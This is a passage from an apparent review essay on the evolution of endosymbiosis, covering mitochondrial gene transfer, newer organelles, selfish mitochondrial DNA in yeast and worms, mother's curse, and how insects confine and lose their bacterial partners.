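The two explanations are compatible, since the central proteins of the electron chain are often hydrophobic too. Neither explains why species differ so much in how many genes their mitochondria keep. Jakobids, a group of single-celled organisms, have up to 67 protein-coding genes in their mitochondria, while some parasites have one or two. Flowering plants have between 19 and 41. Some genes also move far more readily than others. *atp1* has moved to the nucleus at least 16 separate times, while *rps1* has apparently never moved.

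Butenko and colleagues attribute much of this variation to chance. They argue that a relocated gene usually works slightly worse at first, as in the laboratory transfers, so selection removes it in a large population. In a small population with a high mitochondrial mutation rate, the original copy may decay and the worse nuclear copy may spread by random drift. Several genes could move in quick succession before the population recovers. This fits the uneven history, in which gene content changed in bursts and then stayed stable for hundreds of millions of years. But they infer the small populations from this pattern, and nobody has observed such a burst.

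### Younger organelles

The early stages of mitochondria and chloroplasts left no direct record, but biologists can study bacteria that entered single-celled hosts much later. Two of these have become organelles by the usual test, because they import and need proteins that their hosts make.

*Paulinella* is an amoeba with two photosynthetic bodies called chromatophores. They descend from a different cyanobacterium than chloroplasts do. When the amoeba divides, each daughter cell receives one. The chromatophore has lost about two-thirds of its ancestor's genes and keeps about 870. It imports hundreds of proteins, some of which replace ones it can no longer make. Only about 60 genes in the amoeba's nucleus came from the chromatophore, while about 170 came from other bacteria. Most of the imported proteins come from the amoeba's own genes.

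The alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a nitroplast, which turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. *Living together*, published in 2026, describes the nitroplast as the fourth known organelle of bacterial origin, after mitochondria, chloroplasts and the chromatophore. The nitroplast imports more than 350 proteins from the host, and some of them complete chemical pathways for which it has lost some of the genes. Researchers have found no sign that any of its genes moved to the nucleus. The alga can still do without the nitroplast to some extent, since cultures supplied with nitrogen compounds sometimes lose it.

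The two organelles import proteins differently from each other and from mitochondria, so protein import has evolved several times. Chromatophore proteins appear to travel through the Golgi apparatus, which sorts proteins the cell exports. In the nitroplast, 62 percent of the host proteins carry a probable address label at the end rather than the beginning.

Sørensen and colleagues also review two less integrated partnerships. *Angomonas*, a single-celled organism that lives as a commensal in insect guts, hosts a bacterium, and the alga *Epithemia* hosts nitrogen-fixing bacteria called spheroid bodies.

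| Host and symbiont | Age in millions of years | Symbionts per cell | Host proteins found in or on the symbiont | Transferred genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Paulinella*, chromatophore | 90–140 | 2 | hundreds | about 60 |
| *Braarudosphaera*, nitroplast | about 91 | 1 | over 350 | none found |
| *Angomonas*, bacterium | 40–120 | 1 | 7 | at least 1 |
| *Epithemia*, spheroid body | 12–35 | 2–16 | 6 | none among the 6 |

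In the first three, the symbiont divides in step with its host. *Epithemia* also appears to control how many spheroid bodies it has. The protein counts are minimums. The *Epithemia* study, for example, detected only 6.5 percent of the host's predicted proteins.

### Did mitochondria give the host more energy?

Mitochondria supply most of the energy in an animal cell today, but biologists dispute whether acquiring them gave the first host more energy. Nick Lane and William Martin argued in 2010 that it did, and that complex cells could not have evolved otherwise. A bacterium captures energy on its cell membrane, whose area grows more slowly than the cell's volume. It also needs genes near that membrane to keep the electron transport chain in balance, so a very large bacterium has to maintain many copies of its entire genome. Mitochondria add a lot of membrane inside the cell, and each has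 only a tiny genome. In this account, gene loss and transfer created an energy surplus that allowed cells to grow larger, carry larger genomes and engulf prey.

Michael Lynch, who also worked on the model of codependent hosts and symbionts, rejects this in *Endosymbiosis* (2022). He points out that cells with mitochondria grow no faster than bacteria of similar size. Some bacteria have complex internal membranes without mitochondria, and one group can engulf other cells. *Monocercomonoides exilis*, a single-celled organism from the gut of chinchillas, has lost its mitochondria entirely, yet still eats bacteria and swims with four flagella. Lynch also attributes most of the growth in genome size to non-coding DNA that accumulated through random drift, which requires no energy surplus.

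The growth rates are good evidence that modern cells have no general energy advantage. *Monocercomonoides* is weaker evidence about how complex cells originated. Its ancestors had mitochondria, so it shows that a complex cell can survive without them, but not whether one could have evolved without them.

The host's dependence on mitochondria does not establish how much it gained from them either, as the amoebae that came to need their bacteria show. The original host presumably captured energy on its own outer membrane, and it may simply have lost that ability once mitochondria could provide the energy instead. Zachar and Boza note that modern cells could even be said to exploit their mitochondria by tapping their energy. The mitochondrion's long subordination is therefore compatible with the host having gained a lot, a little or nothing.

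### Did gene transfer cause subordination?

Once gene transfer leaves the only working copy of even one essential gene in the host's nucleus, any of the symbiont's descendants that leave the host for good will die. The symbiont's lineage then lasts only as long as some host lineage does, which brings their reproductive interests closer together.

A symbiont that can't leave its host may still multiply too fast inside it. To control copying, the host needs proteins that act on the symbiont's DNA or its division, but these proteins don't have to come from transferred genes. In *Angomonas*, none of the seven host proteins appears to come from the bacterium. Three of them gather where the bacterium divides, and two of those three resemble proteins that other cells use to divide their mitochondria or chloroplasts. The nitroplast divides in step with its host, although no gene transfer has been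 found. About a fifth of the longer proteins that the chromatophore imports help to copy, repair or read genes, so *Paulinella* probably influences the copying of chromatophore DNA directly.

Gene transfer is therefore not necessary for subordination. It probably did not come first in most cases either, because a relocated gene is useless to the organelle until its protein can get back in. More likely, the symbiont first passed regularly from parent to offspring, then a few host proteins began to act on it, and wider protein import later allowed it to lose genes. Gene transfer would have made the symbiont's existing subordination much harder to reverse.

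This order is an inference, because the four partnerships in the table are separate lineages rather than stages of one process. Age does not predict how integrated the partners are. The *Angomonas* bacterium may be as old as the nitroplast, yet researchers have found only one-fiftieth as many host proteins in it.

Control can evolve in either direction from the same starting point, at least in simulation. *Intracellular signaling in proto-eukaryotes evolves to alleviate regulatory conflicts of endosymbiosis* (von der Dunk, Hogeweg and Snel, 2024) simulated ten populations of simple cells that depended on symbionts living inside them. Both partners had genes that controlled when they divided, and the products of those genes leaked between them. Three populations died out. Of the other seven, hosts evolved control of symbiont division in two, symbionts evolved control of their hosts in one,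 and control ran both ways in four. In the most successful population, the host controlled all six of the symbiont's regulatory genes, even though the symbiont still held most of the genes for routine functions. Without leakage, no signalling evolved, and the partners coordinated their division without it. Ten runs are too few to show how often each outcome would occur in nature.

Moving a gene to the nucleus also removes it from the competition among organelles. The cell copies its nuclear genes once per division, however fast any one mitochondrion multiplies. The genes that remain in the mitochondria are still copied there, where a mutant can multiply faster than its neighbours.

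## Mitochondria that still spread at their host's expense

Such mutants are easiest to study in baker's yeast, which can survive by fermenting sugar when its mitochondria stop working. Some yeast cells have lost large parts of their mitochondrial DNA and can no longer respire. They grow slowly and form small colonies, so geneticists call them petites.

### Yeast that cannot respire

When a petite cell mates with a normal one, the offspring inherit mitochondrial DNA from both parents. The normal DNA could restore respiration, but the petite DNA often takes over. Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues (2025), in *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast*, crossed 22 petite strains with normal yeast. Depending on the strain, between 19 and 90 percent of the offspring could not respire. With another strain, which keeps only a tiny fragment of its mitochondrial DNA, 99 percent could not.

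Petite DNA takes over partly because petite cells contain more copies of their mitochondrial DNA than normal cells do, so they contribute more copies to the offspring. The strains with the most copies tended to take over most often. But when Kashko and colleagues simulated the crosses, this head start alone did not account for the results. Petite DNA also had to multiply faster than normal DNA inside the mixed cells. Among the 22 strains, the length of the remaining DNA had no clear relation to its success, which suggests that this faster multiplication is not simply due to shorter molecules taking less time to copy.

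Selection among cells works in the opposite direction, because cells that respire grow faster. Kashko and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Taylor, Zeyl and Cooke built yeast strains whose cells contained both normal and petite mitochondrial DNA, and grew them in populations of different sizes. The inability to respire evolved only in the small populations. For comparison, they followed mitochondrial mutations that make yeast resistant to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. These mutations showed no tendency to become more or less common at any population size.

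The comparison shows that small populations do not favour mitochondrial mutations in general. They favoured the petites because petite DNA has an advantage inside the cell, and selection among so few cells could not cancel it, as Lynch and colleagues' model would predict.

Mixing between lineages also helps petites. *Rapid evolution of cheating mitochondrial genomes in small yeast populations* (2013) reports that few newly arisen petites could outcompete normal mitochondrial DNA. But when the experimenters forced the yeast to keep mating with other yeast, petites with that ability evolved, even in populations repeatedly cut down to a few cells.

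### A deletion that persists in worms

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* needs its mitochondria, yet one laboratory strain has carried a damaging mitochondrial DNA deletion, *uaDf5*, for many generations. The deletion affects four protein-coding genes and seven genes for RNA molecules that help make proteins. About 60 percent of a typical carrier's mitochondrial DNA has the deletion, and the rest is normal. Carriers respire less, develop more slowly and leave fewer offspring. *A persistent mitochondrial deletion reduces fitness and sperm performance in heteroplasmic populations* reports that their sperm also swim poorly, although cultures of carriers look healthy under ordinary laboratory conditions.

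Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, measured selection inside worms and selection among worms separately. To measure selection inside worms, they kept 30 family lines apart so that worms from different lines could not compete. The share of mitochondrial genomes carrying the deletion fell between mother and embryo, then rose as the embryo developed, and on average ended up higher than in the mother. This gain shrank as the share approached 75 to 80 percent.

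Gitschlag and colleagues kept carriers and normal worms on the same plates for ten generations to measure selection among worms. The proportion of carriers fell in all eight populations. In populations made up only of carriers, the share of mitochondrial DNA with the deletion stayed near 60 percent. They propose that the two kinds of selection balance at about that level. The balance depends on the absence of normal worms, since competition with them reduces the proportion of carriers.

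The worm's own regulation helps the deletion spread. Mutant copies accumulate on top of the usual number of normal copies, which raises the worm's total mitochondrial DNA. Poor respiration also triggers a stress response that makes more mitochondria, including more faulty ones.

Food affects the balance mainly inside the worm. Gitschlag and colleagues fed some worms a standard diet of dead bacteria and others the same food diluted a hundredfold. The deletion's share rose during development on the standard diet but not on the diluted one. Well-fed worms grow more egg-producing tissue and copy more mitochondrial DNA, so the deletion has more chances to multiply. When the researchers disabled the worms' insulin signalling, which normally responds to food, the deletion's share was lower even though the worms had plenty to eat.

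Besides extra copying, the deletion needs a worm protein called DAF-16, which helps the worm survive hunger. In worms without DAF-16, a richer diet raised the amount of mitochondrial DNA but not the deletion's share of it. Hunger also strengthened selection against carriers in these worms, but had no significant effect on it when DAF-16 was present. By helping hungry carriers cope, the protein shields the deletion from selection among worms.

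*Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution* (Howe and Denver, 2008) reports similar deletions in natural strains of a related worm. Strains with a higher proportion of the deletion left fewer offspring. For *Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies in Small, but not Large, Experimental Populations*, Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues (2015) kept this species in populations of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 worms for up to 50 generations. The deletions spread in small populations but not in large ones, as in yeast.

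### Plants that make no pollen

Petite DNA and *uaDf5* spread even though they harm their hosts' reproduction, which means selection among hosts works against them. Selection among hosts doesn't work against some plant mitochondria in this way, because they harm only male reproduction, which doesn't transmit them.

In many plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant making pollen therefore doesn't reduce how many mitochondria are passed on, and can increase it if the plant then makes more seeds. Edmands (2024) notes in *Mother's Curse effects on lifespan and aging* that such mutations have increased female fertility in plants that normally produce both pollen and seeds. Botanists call the condition cytoplasmic male sterility because mitochondria are in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus.

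Nuclear genes pass through pollen as well as seeds, so selection favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production, called restorer genes. According to *Identification of fertility-related genes for maize CMS-S via Bulked Segregant RNA-Seq*, most restorers encode pentatricopeptide repeat proteins, which bind RNA. Many of these proteins interfere with the RNA that mitochondria make from the sterility gene. The sterility gene stays in the mitochondria, so sterility can return in offspring that don't inherit the restorer.

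Breeders use both kinds of gene to produce hybrid seed. They have to stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, and mitochondria that cause male sterility do this without anyone having to remove the pollen-making parts by hand. The other parent supplies a restorer gene, so the hybrid crop makes pollen and sets grain.

In the 1960s, American maize breeders relied heavily on mitochondria from a Texas line that made the plants male-sterile. *Transformation and analysis of tobacco plant var Petit havana with T-urf13 gene* traces this sterility to a gene that arose when pieces of mitochondrial DNA recombined. About 88 percent of the gene's sequence came from a stretch that normally encodes no protein. The gene's protein sits in the inner mitochondrial membrane. Mitochondria degenerate in the tissue that nourishes developing pollen, but biologists have not worked out exactly how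 the protein causes sterility.

The same protein makes maize sensitive to a toxin from one strain of the fungus *Bipolaris maydis*. In 1970 that strain caused an epidemic of southern corn leaf blight in the United States. Restorer genes had brought back the pollen without removing this sensitivity. *Comparative transcriptome analysis of isonuclear-alloplasmic lines unmask key transcription factor genes* reports that breeders have since largely abandoned the Texas mitochondria.

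Breeders, rather than natural selection, had made these mitochondria common in American fields, because sterility was useful to them. This gave a large part of the crop the same weakness. Sunflower breeders still take a similar risk. *Map and sequence-based chromosome walking towards cloning of the male fertility restoration gene* reports that the industry has relied mostly on a single type of sterility-causing mitochondria for over 50 years, although researchers have described more than 70 types.

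### Harm to males in flies and humans

Steven Frank and Laurence Hurst applied the same reasoning to animals in the 1990s, as *Inheritance through the cytoplasm* recounts. A mitochondrial mutation that gave females 1 percent more daughters but halved their sons' fertility would become more common in every generation, as long as enough fertile males remained. Sons don't pass on mitochondria, so their losses would have no direct effect on the mutation. A mutation that harms sons and makes no difference to daughters can also spread by chance, because selection does not remove it. Biologists call this mother's curse.

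Selection can still act indirectly on harm to males. If sisters mate with their brothers, a male's infertility reduces the number of offspring his sister has, and she does pass on the mitochondria they share. The same applies if males help their sisters in other ways.

Fruit flies provide the strongest animal evidence. *A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility* describes a mutation that damages sperm without impairing other functions in males or females. Some nuclear genomes fully restore male fertility, much as restorer genes do in plants. *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* (Carnegie, Reuter and colleagues, 2021) tested the mother's curse hypothesis more broadly by combining nine nuclear genomes with nine mitochondrial ones. Edmands counts it among several fly studies in which differences in mitochondrial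 DNA affected males more than females, as the hypothesis predicts.

Other fly experiments suggest the opposite. *Temperature-Sensitive Reproduction and the Physiological and Evolutionary Potential for Mother's Curse* (Montooth, Dhawanjewar and Meiklejohn, 2019) reports that a mismatch between mitochondrial and nuclear genes generally harmed females more than males. The mismatch reduced male fertility only in flies raised at high temperatures, and a change of diet partly reversed the damage.

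In humans, the best candidate for mother's curse is Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a mitochondrial disease that damages sight and affects about three times as many men as women. In a 2017 study cited by Edmands, Milot and colleagues concluded that mother's curse had neutralised natural selection against the disease for three centuries. The evidence on fertility is weaker. An early study linked men's mitochondrial DNA to how well their sperm swim, but later studies did not find the link.

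Edmands concludes that mother's curse is a poor general predictor of sex differences in lifespan. The hypothesis is consistent with women usually living longer than men, but in many birds and butterflies males live longer, even though they too inherit their mitochondria from their mothers. A comparison of 108 mammal species found no sign that mitochondrial mutations shorten male lives more than female ones.

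Nuclear genes may be masking some of the harm. If they already compensate for a mitochondrial mutation, males look healthy until a cross separates the mutation from those genes. That would explain why much of the evidence comes from animals that are easy to cross, but it also makes the idea hard to test in humans. The plant cases and the fly mutation show that selection can fail to remove mitochondrial mutations that harm males, but how often this happens in animals is uncertain.

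### One-parent inheritance

Inheriting mitochondria only from mothers exposes males to this harm, but it also keeps mitochondria from different families apart. If both parents passed on mitochondria, a fast-copying mutant could spread from family to family, as petite DNA does when yeast cells mate.

*Gatekeepers of the Germ Line* describes how many animals exclude the father's mitochondria in two stages. Sperm lose most or all of their mitochondrial DNA as they develop, and the fertilised egg then breaks down the mitochondria that enter with the sperm. Some offspring still inherit paternal mitochondrial DNA, and Edmands reports that their share ranges from about one in a million in mice to 6 percent in one fruit fly species.

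*Optimal Organelle Inheritance Strategies Under Different Changing Environments and Mutational Pressures* (García-Pascual, Nordbotten and Johnston, 2026) describes simulations in which leakage preserves different versions of mitochondrial DNA, one of which may work better if the environment changes. But in these simulations, leakage also helps a useless mutant persist and spread if the mutant copies itself faster than normal DNA.

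One-parent inheritance also does nothing to stop mutants that arise in the mother's own line. The mutant *uaDf5*, for example, persists in worms that inherit mitochondria only from their mothers.

### The bottleneck in egg cells

The amount of mitochondrial DNA per cell falls sharply early in egg development and later recovers. Because of this drop, called the mitochondrial bottleneck, each egg's mitochondrial DNA descends from a small sample of the mother's copies.

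If a fifth of a mother's mitochondrial DNA is mutant and each egg's supply descends from ten copies picked at random, about one egg in nine receives no mutant copies. With 100 copies, about one egg in five billion receives none. The average share of mutant DNA is the same in both cases, but it varies more from egg to egg when fewer copies are picked, which gives selection among the offspring larger differences to act on.

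The bottleneck thus protects the host the same way that having few founding symbionts does in Frank's model. In the simulations of García-Pascual and colleagues, a useless mutant with a 10 percent copying advantage did great damage when cells held many copies, but selection among hosts could offset that advantage when cells held few.

In *The bottleneck for maternal transmission of mtDNA is linked to purifying selection*, Kremer, Golder and colleagues (2025) changed the bottleneck in mice. They used a faulty copying enzyme to create random mitochondrial mutations in a single generation, then tracked the mutations through females with different nuclear genes. Some of these genes changed the number of mitochondrial DNA copies, and others impaired autophagy, by which cells break down and recycle their own parts. They then counted mutations in 161 descendants.

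| Change to the mice | Median number of mitochondrial mutations per mouse |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5 |
| Fewer mitochondrial DNA copies | 29 |
| More mitochondrial DNA copies | 58 |
| General autophagy impaired | 74 |
| Targeted removal of damaged mitochondria impaired | 39 |

Mice from the tighter bottleneck had fewer mutations, but the mutations that remained were present in a larger share of their mitochondrial DNA. Kremer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck strengthens selection against harmful mutations. But a small sample of mitochondrial DNA also loses mutations by chance, whether or not they are harmful. If selection was responsible, mutations that alter proteins should have become rarer relative to silent ones. The most common values of that ratio shifted in the expected direction, but the medians did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment is therefore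 better evidence that a tight bottleneck reduces the number of inherited mutations than that selection causes the reduction.

### Removing faulty mitochondria

Autophagy can also remove faulty mitochondria directly. Gitschlag and colleagues report that in earlier experiments on *C. elegans*, disabling *pdr-1*, a gene involved in this removal, raised the share of *uaDf5*. In the mice, impairing general autophagy nearly doubled the number of mutations, while disabling a protein that targets damaged mitochondria hardly changed it. Kremer and colleagues suggest that targeted removal begins only when a large enough share of the mitochondrial DNA carries a given mutation, and that other removal pathways may compensate when one fails.

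A mutation can therefore escape removal while it is rare. A mutation that damages only sperm or pollen is also likely to escape removal in the egg, because the affected mitochondria may work normally there.

These controls leave many harmful mutations in human populations. *The need for high-quality oocyte mitochondria at extreme ploidy dictates mammalian germline development* estimates that about 1 in 200 people carry a mitochondrial mutation and that about 1 in 5,000 births is affected by mitochondrial disease. Not all of these mutations spread by being copied faster, as petite DNA does, since a mutation can also become common in a family by chance.

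## Bacteria that insects confine, feed and kill

Animal egg cells limit faulty mitochondria by passing on a small sample and breaking some down. Many insects control whole bacteria in much the same way. They house the bacteria in special cells, regulate what reaches them, and pass a sample to their offspring. Some also digest bacteria they no longer need.

### Cells that house bacteria

Aphids need *Buchnera* for the essential amino acids, which animals cannot make themselves. *Buchnera* makes them from other amino acids that the aphid supplies. *Trading amino acids at the aphid–Buchnera symbiotic interface* (Feng, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) describes how the bacteria live in cells called bacteriocytes. Each bacteriocyte holds thousands of *Buchnera*, and the aphid wraps each one in its own membrane.

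Feng and colleagues found a protein that carries five small amino acids, including proline and serine, across this membrane. It does not carry glutamine, which is plentiful in the surrounding cell and would otherwise compete with the scarcer ones for transport. Some of the chemical pathways also need enzymes from both partners.

Aphids and *Buchnera* have been associated for more than 100 million years, according to *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer*. *Buchnera* can no longer multiply outside bacteriocytes, and aphids without it grow slowly and are sterile. *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid–Buchnera Symbiosis* reports that *Buchnera* has lost many of the genes bacteria use to regulate their own growth and division. The aphid therefore probably plays a large part in controlling how many *Buchnera* it carries.

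The mother also controls which bacteria reach her embryos. Her bacteriocytes release *Buchnera* into a narrow gap, and the young embryo beside them takes the bacteria in. *Cellular mechanism for selective vertical transmission of an obligate insect symbiont* (Koga, Meng and colleagues, 2012) reports that in aphids also carrying *Serratia*, a bacterium aphids can live without, the mother's bacteriocytes passed on *Buchnera* but not *Serratia*. The embryo appears to be less selective and to take in whatever bacteria are next to it, which may be how *Serratia* gets in by other routes.

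### How weevils keep their bacteria in place

Grain weevils are beetles that live on stored cereals, which are rich in starch but poor in amino acids and vitamins. The bacterium *Sodalis pierantonius* supplies some of the missing nutrients. It replaced an older partner, *Nardonella*, about 20 million years ago. Sørensen and colleagues report that the *Sodalis* genome still has about 4.5 million DNA letters, at least seven times as many as *Buchnera*'s. *Endosymbiont-containing germarium transcriptional survey in a cereal weevil* reports that *Sodalis* still carries genes related to virulence, the ability to cause disease. The weevil does not wrap each bacterium in a membrane, so *Sodalis* lies loose inside the bacteriocyte.

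Login and colleagues (2011), in *Antimicrobial peptides keep insect endosymbionts under control*, identified what keeps *Sodalis* inside the weevil's bacteriocytes. These cells make large amounts of coleoptericin-A (ColA), a small immune protein that can kill bacteria. Using antibodies that bind to ColA, Login and colleagues found it inside the bacteria. They also exposed the gut bacterium *E. coli* to ColA under conditions too mild to kill it. The *E. coli* stopped dividing and swelled into giant cells, much as *Sodalis* grows into long threads in weevils. *Endosymbiont Tolerance and Control within Insect Hosts* suggests that ColA enters through proteins in the bacterium's outer membrane and acts on a protein called GroEL, because mutations in the gene for GroEL also produce giant *E. coli*.

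Login and colleagues then silenced the *colA* gene in weevil larvae with RNA interference, which destroys the RNA copies of a chosen gene. The bacteria began dividing again, became smaller, left the bacteriocytes and spread into other tissues. The bacteriocyte's membrane evidently could not hold them by itself, so the weevil has to keep making the peptide.

Weevils may have used this method of control before *Sodalis* arrived. Sørensen and colleagues report that the antibodies against ColA also reacted with the older partner, *Nardonella*, taken from a palm weevil species that still carries it.

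### Digesting bacteria after use

Yong (2014) reports in *Lessons from Nature* that the number of bacteria in a weevil's gut quadruples in the first week of adulthood and falls to zero by the end of the second. The bacteria multiply while the adult shell hardens, a process that requires large amounts of two amino acids that are rare in grain. When researchers killed the bacteria early in the weevils' lives, the adults had paler, thinner and weaker shells.

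In *Insects Recycle Endosymbionts when the Benefit Is Over*, Vigneron, Masson and colleagues (2014) found that the weevil digests the bacteria once its shell is complete. It does this by autophagy, the process that also removes faulty mitochondria. The cells that housed the bacteria self-destruct. The weevil recovers some of the material it gave the bacteria and no longer has to feed them.

Researchers are less sure what starts the digestion. The weevil turns the two amino acids into DOPA, a shell ingredient that builds up when the shell is finished. DOPA can apparently speed up the digestion, since weevils that ate extra DOPA eliminated their bacteria two days early. But something other than this build-up probably starts it, because *Coordination of host and endosymbiont gene expression governs endosymbiont growth and elimination* reports that DOPA rises during the clearance rather than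 before it, while autophagy genes become gradually more active from the third day of adulthood.

The weevil's control over the growth phase is also incomplete. *Weevil Carbohydrate Intake Triggers Endosymbiont Proliferation* describes young adults that ate, starved, then ate again. Their bacteria multiplied, declined and multiplied again, with each peak half the usual height. The weevils still finished their shells after the second peak. Some of the normal increase may therefore reflect plentiful food rather than the weevil's needs, although these weevils had two periods of bacterial growth instead of one. The faulty mitochondrial DNA in Gitschlag and colleagues' worms also did better when food was plentiful.

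The weevil spares a smaller group of bacteria in its ovaries and passes them to its offspring. Yong compares the gut bacteria to worker ants, which die without reproducing while their close relative, the queen, founds new colonies. Gut and ovary bacteria descend from the same inherited stock, so the digested bacteria's genes survive in their relatives. The arrangement also limits defection, because a mutant that multiplied faster in the gut or resisted digestion would leave no descendants in the next generation of weevils unless it also reached the ovaries.

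### Do symbionts gain from living in hosts?

Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024), in *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, looked for evidence that helpful symbionts benefit too. They pooled 63 studies of symbionts that help their hosts under at least some conditions. Only 11 of the studies, with 20 measurements in total, compared how well a symbiont did with and without its host. On average, symbionts did not do significantly better or worse with a host than without one (p = 0.53, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time).

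Symbionts may still benefit, because twenty widely scattered measurements could easily miss a real benefit or harm. Some of the studies may have compared bacteria in a cramped host with bacteria in a roomy flask of rich broth, which is weak evidence of how they would fare in nature. Hoang and colleagues suggest that hosts may hold symbiont numbers down enough to cancel any benefit, but their data cannot distinguish this explanation from the others.

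The comparison could not include *Buchnera* because it does not grow outside aphids. This dependence is not evidence that *Buchnera* gained from the association.

Another part of the analysis used 25 studies that tracked symbiont numbers as hosts aged. Older hosts generally had more symbionts. In five of the studies, including the one on weevils, the numbers peaked and then fell, as one would expect if hosts reduced their symbiont populations.

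### Muller's ratchet

Strict confinement also damages the bacteria's genes. Bacteria that meet other strains can sometimes replace a broken gene with a working copy. *Buchnera* passes only from mother to offspring and has little chance to exchange DNA with other strains, so slightly harmful mutations accumulate, a process called Muller's ratchet.

*Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* explains how Muller's ratchet works. In a small population, the individuals with the fewest mutations may fail to reproduce by bad luck. Every surviving lineage then carries more mutations than they did. Without exchanging DNA, two lineages with different damaged genes cannot combine their working copies, so the loss is permanent unless a rare mutation reverses the damage. Each time chance removes the least mutated of the remaining lineages, the minimum number of mutations in the population rises again.

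Passing on only a few bacteria helps the host against fast-copying mutants but speeds up the loss of healthy genes. A small sample of bacteria can leave an egg without any healthy ones, just as a small sample of mitochondrial DNA can leave it without mutants. Aphids pass about 1,800 *Buchnera* cells to each egg, but *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis* reports that the genetic make-up of *Buchnera* changes as much from one generation to the next as it would in a population of only 10 to 20 cells.

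The ratchet advances for the whole species only when every host family has lost the healthy type of bacterium. Selection among hosts can slow this process, especially in a large insect population.

In the 1990s, the biologist Nancy Moran found evidence of the ratchet in *Buchnera*. Its genes had evolved unusually fast, and the extra changes were concentrated at positions that alter proteins, as expected if selection was failing to remove slightly harmful mutations. *Buchnera* also makes large amounts of a protein that helps other proteins fold, which Moran suggested compensates for the damage.

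*Stochasticity, determinism, and contingency shape genome evolution of endosymbiotic bacteria* compares 297 genes that bacteria living in lice share with a relative, *Sodalis praecaptivus*. Selection against changes to proteins appeared stronger in the louse bacteria with the smallest genomes. One possible reason is that a gene matters more once the genes that could compensate for it are lost. The ratchet may therefore do most of its damage early and then slow down.

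Genomes can nevertheless become extremely small. *Buchnera* has 400 to 600 genes in 420,000 to 650,000 DNA letters. According to *The tiniest genomes shrink much further*, bacteria in two groups of planthoppers, which are sap-feeding insects, have genomes of only about 50,000 letters and can make just one essential amino acid. The steepest losses followed the arrival of additional microbes or changes in how the insects lived.

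Selection can favour harmful mutations. A single missing letter in *Buchnera*'s DNA greatly reduces an aphid's ability to survive heat. *Dynamics of a recurrent Buchnera mutation that affects thermal tolerance* reports that in aphids kept at 20°C, this mutation took over far more often than the estimated mutation rate could explain, so selection must have favoured it. The mutation also recurs in the wild but seldom becomes common. Other experiments with mixed *Buchnera* strains found that a new mutant can spread quickly inside aphids without measurably affecting the aphids' reproduction. The bacteria still compete inside their host after 100 million years of confinement.

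### A partner that split into pieces

Most cicadas feed on sap with the help of two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, which supply different nutrients. Genetic decay has complicated this partnership in some species, where *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages, none of which has a complete set of genes.

If one *Hodgkinia* cell loses gene A and another loses gene B, both can survive by sharing the products of their working genes. If their descendants then replace all the bacteria that still have both genes, the cicada needs both lineages to get what one used to provide. Further losses can divide the genes among more lineages. *No Transcriptional Compensation for Extreme Gene Dosage Imbalance in Fragmented Bacterial Endosymbionts* (Spencer, Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) reports that some cicadas carry at least a dozen lineages, whose genomes together are more than ten times as large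 as the original genome.

Each egg must now receive every lineage, including the rare ones. In *Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*, Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2018) predicted that cicadas with more lineages would put more *Hodgkinia* cells into each egg, then estimated the numbers from microscope images.

| Cicada | *Hodgkinia* lineages | *Hodgkinia* cells per egg | *Hodgkinia* cells for each *Sulcia* cell |
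|---|---|---|---|
| *Tettigades ulnaria* | 1 | 4,889 | about 1 |
| *Tettigades chilensis* | 6 | about 12,000 | 2.4 |
| *Magicicada septendecim* | at least 12 | 30,154 | 11.2 |

Only *M. septendecim* had significantly more *Hodgkinia* cells than the other species, but the ratio of *Hodgkinia* to *Sulcia* rises across all three. Every egg that Campbell and colleagues tested contained all the lineages their method could track. They suspect that having to supply so many bacteria is one of the main burdens the splitting puts on the host, though they did not measure it. If they are right, *Hodgkinia* has gained copies while harming its host, which amounts to defection. It gained them by losing genes, and no lineage had to copy itself faster than the others.

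The bacteria do not correct the imbalance themselves. Spencer and colleagues measured DNA and RNA in six cicada species. In one of them, the rarest lineage made up only 2 percent of the *Hodgkinia* cells. If a gene survived only in a rare lineage, the bacteria generally made correspondingly little RNA from it. Even *Hodgkinia* that had never split controlled its genes poorly. In one species with unsplit *Hodgkinia*, 44 to 49 percent of the bacterium's RNA came from the wrong strand of the DNA, compared with 13 to 16 percent in *Sulcia*.

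### Replacing a failing partner

Several groups of cicadas have lost *Hodgkinia* and now carry fungi closely related to *Ophiocordyceps*, a group known for parasites that kill insects. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas Provides New Insights* finds that the family trees of the fungi and the cicadas mostly do not match, which suggests that cicadas have acquired or exchanged these fungi repeatedly. Some aphids have replaced *Buchnera* with another bacterium or a yeast-like fungus that has the genes to make the missing nutrients.

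But insects do not always replace these bacteria. *Sulcia* has lived inside insects for at least 250 million years, and every cicada species examined has kept it. It lives in the same organ as *Hodgkinia* and passes through the same eggs, but its DNA changes 50 to 100 times more slowly. Confinement and the small number of bacteria passed to each egg therefore cannot alone explain why *Hodgkinia* degenerated. It probably degenerated partly because its DNA changes faster.

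Insects have confined their bacteria more successfully than they have kept them working. ColA can stop *Sodalis* from dividing, but it cannot repair a broken gene. The hosts' main protection against genetic decay is selection among insects, which removes families with badly damaged bacteria but can leave small defects until they add up. *Buchnera* and *Sulcia* show that a confined partner can remain useful for more than 100 million years. These surviving cases probably make such partnerships look safer than they are, because insects whose bacteria failed before a replacement arrived would have died out.

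## Wolbachia, a parasite that can become useful

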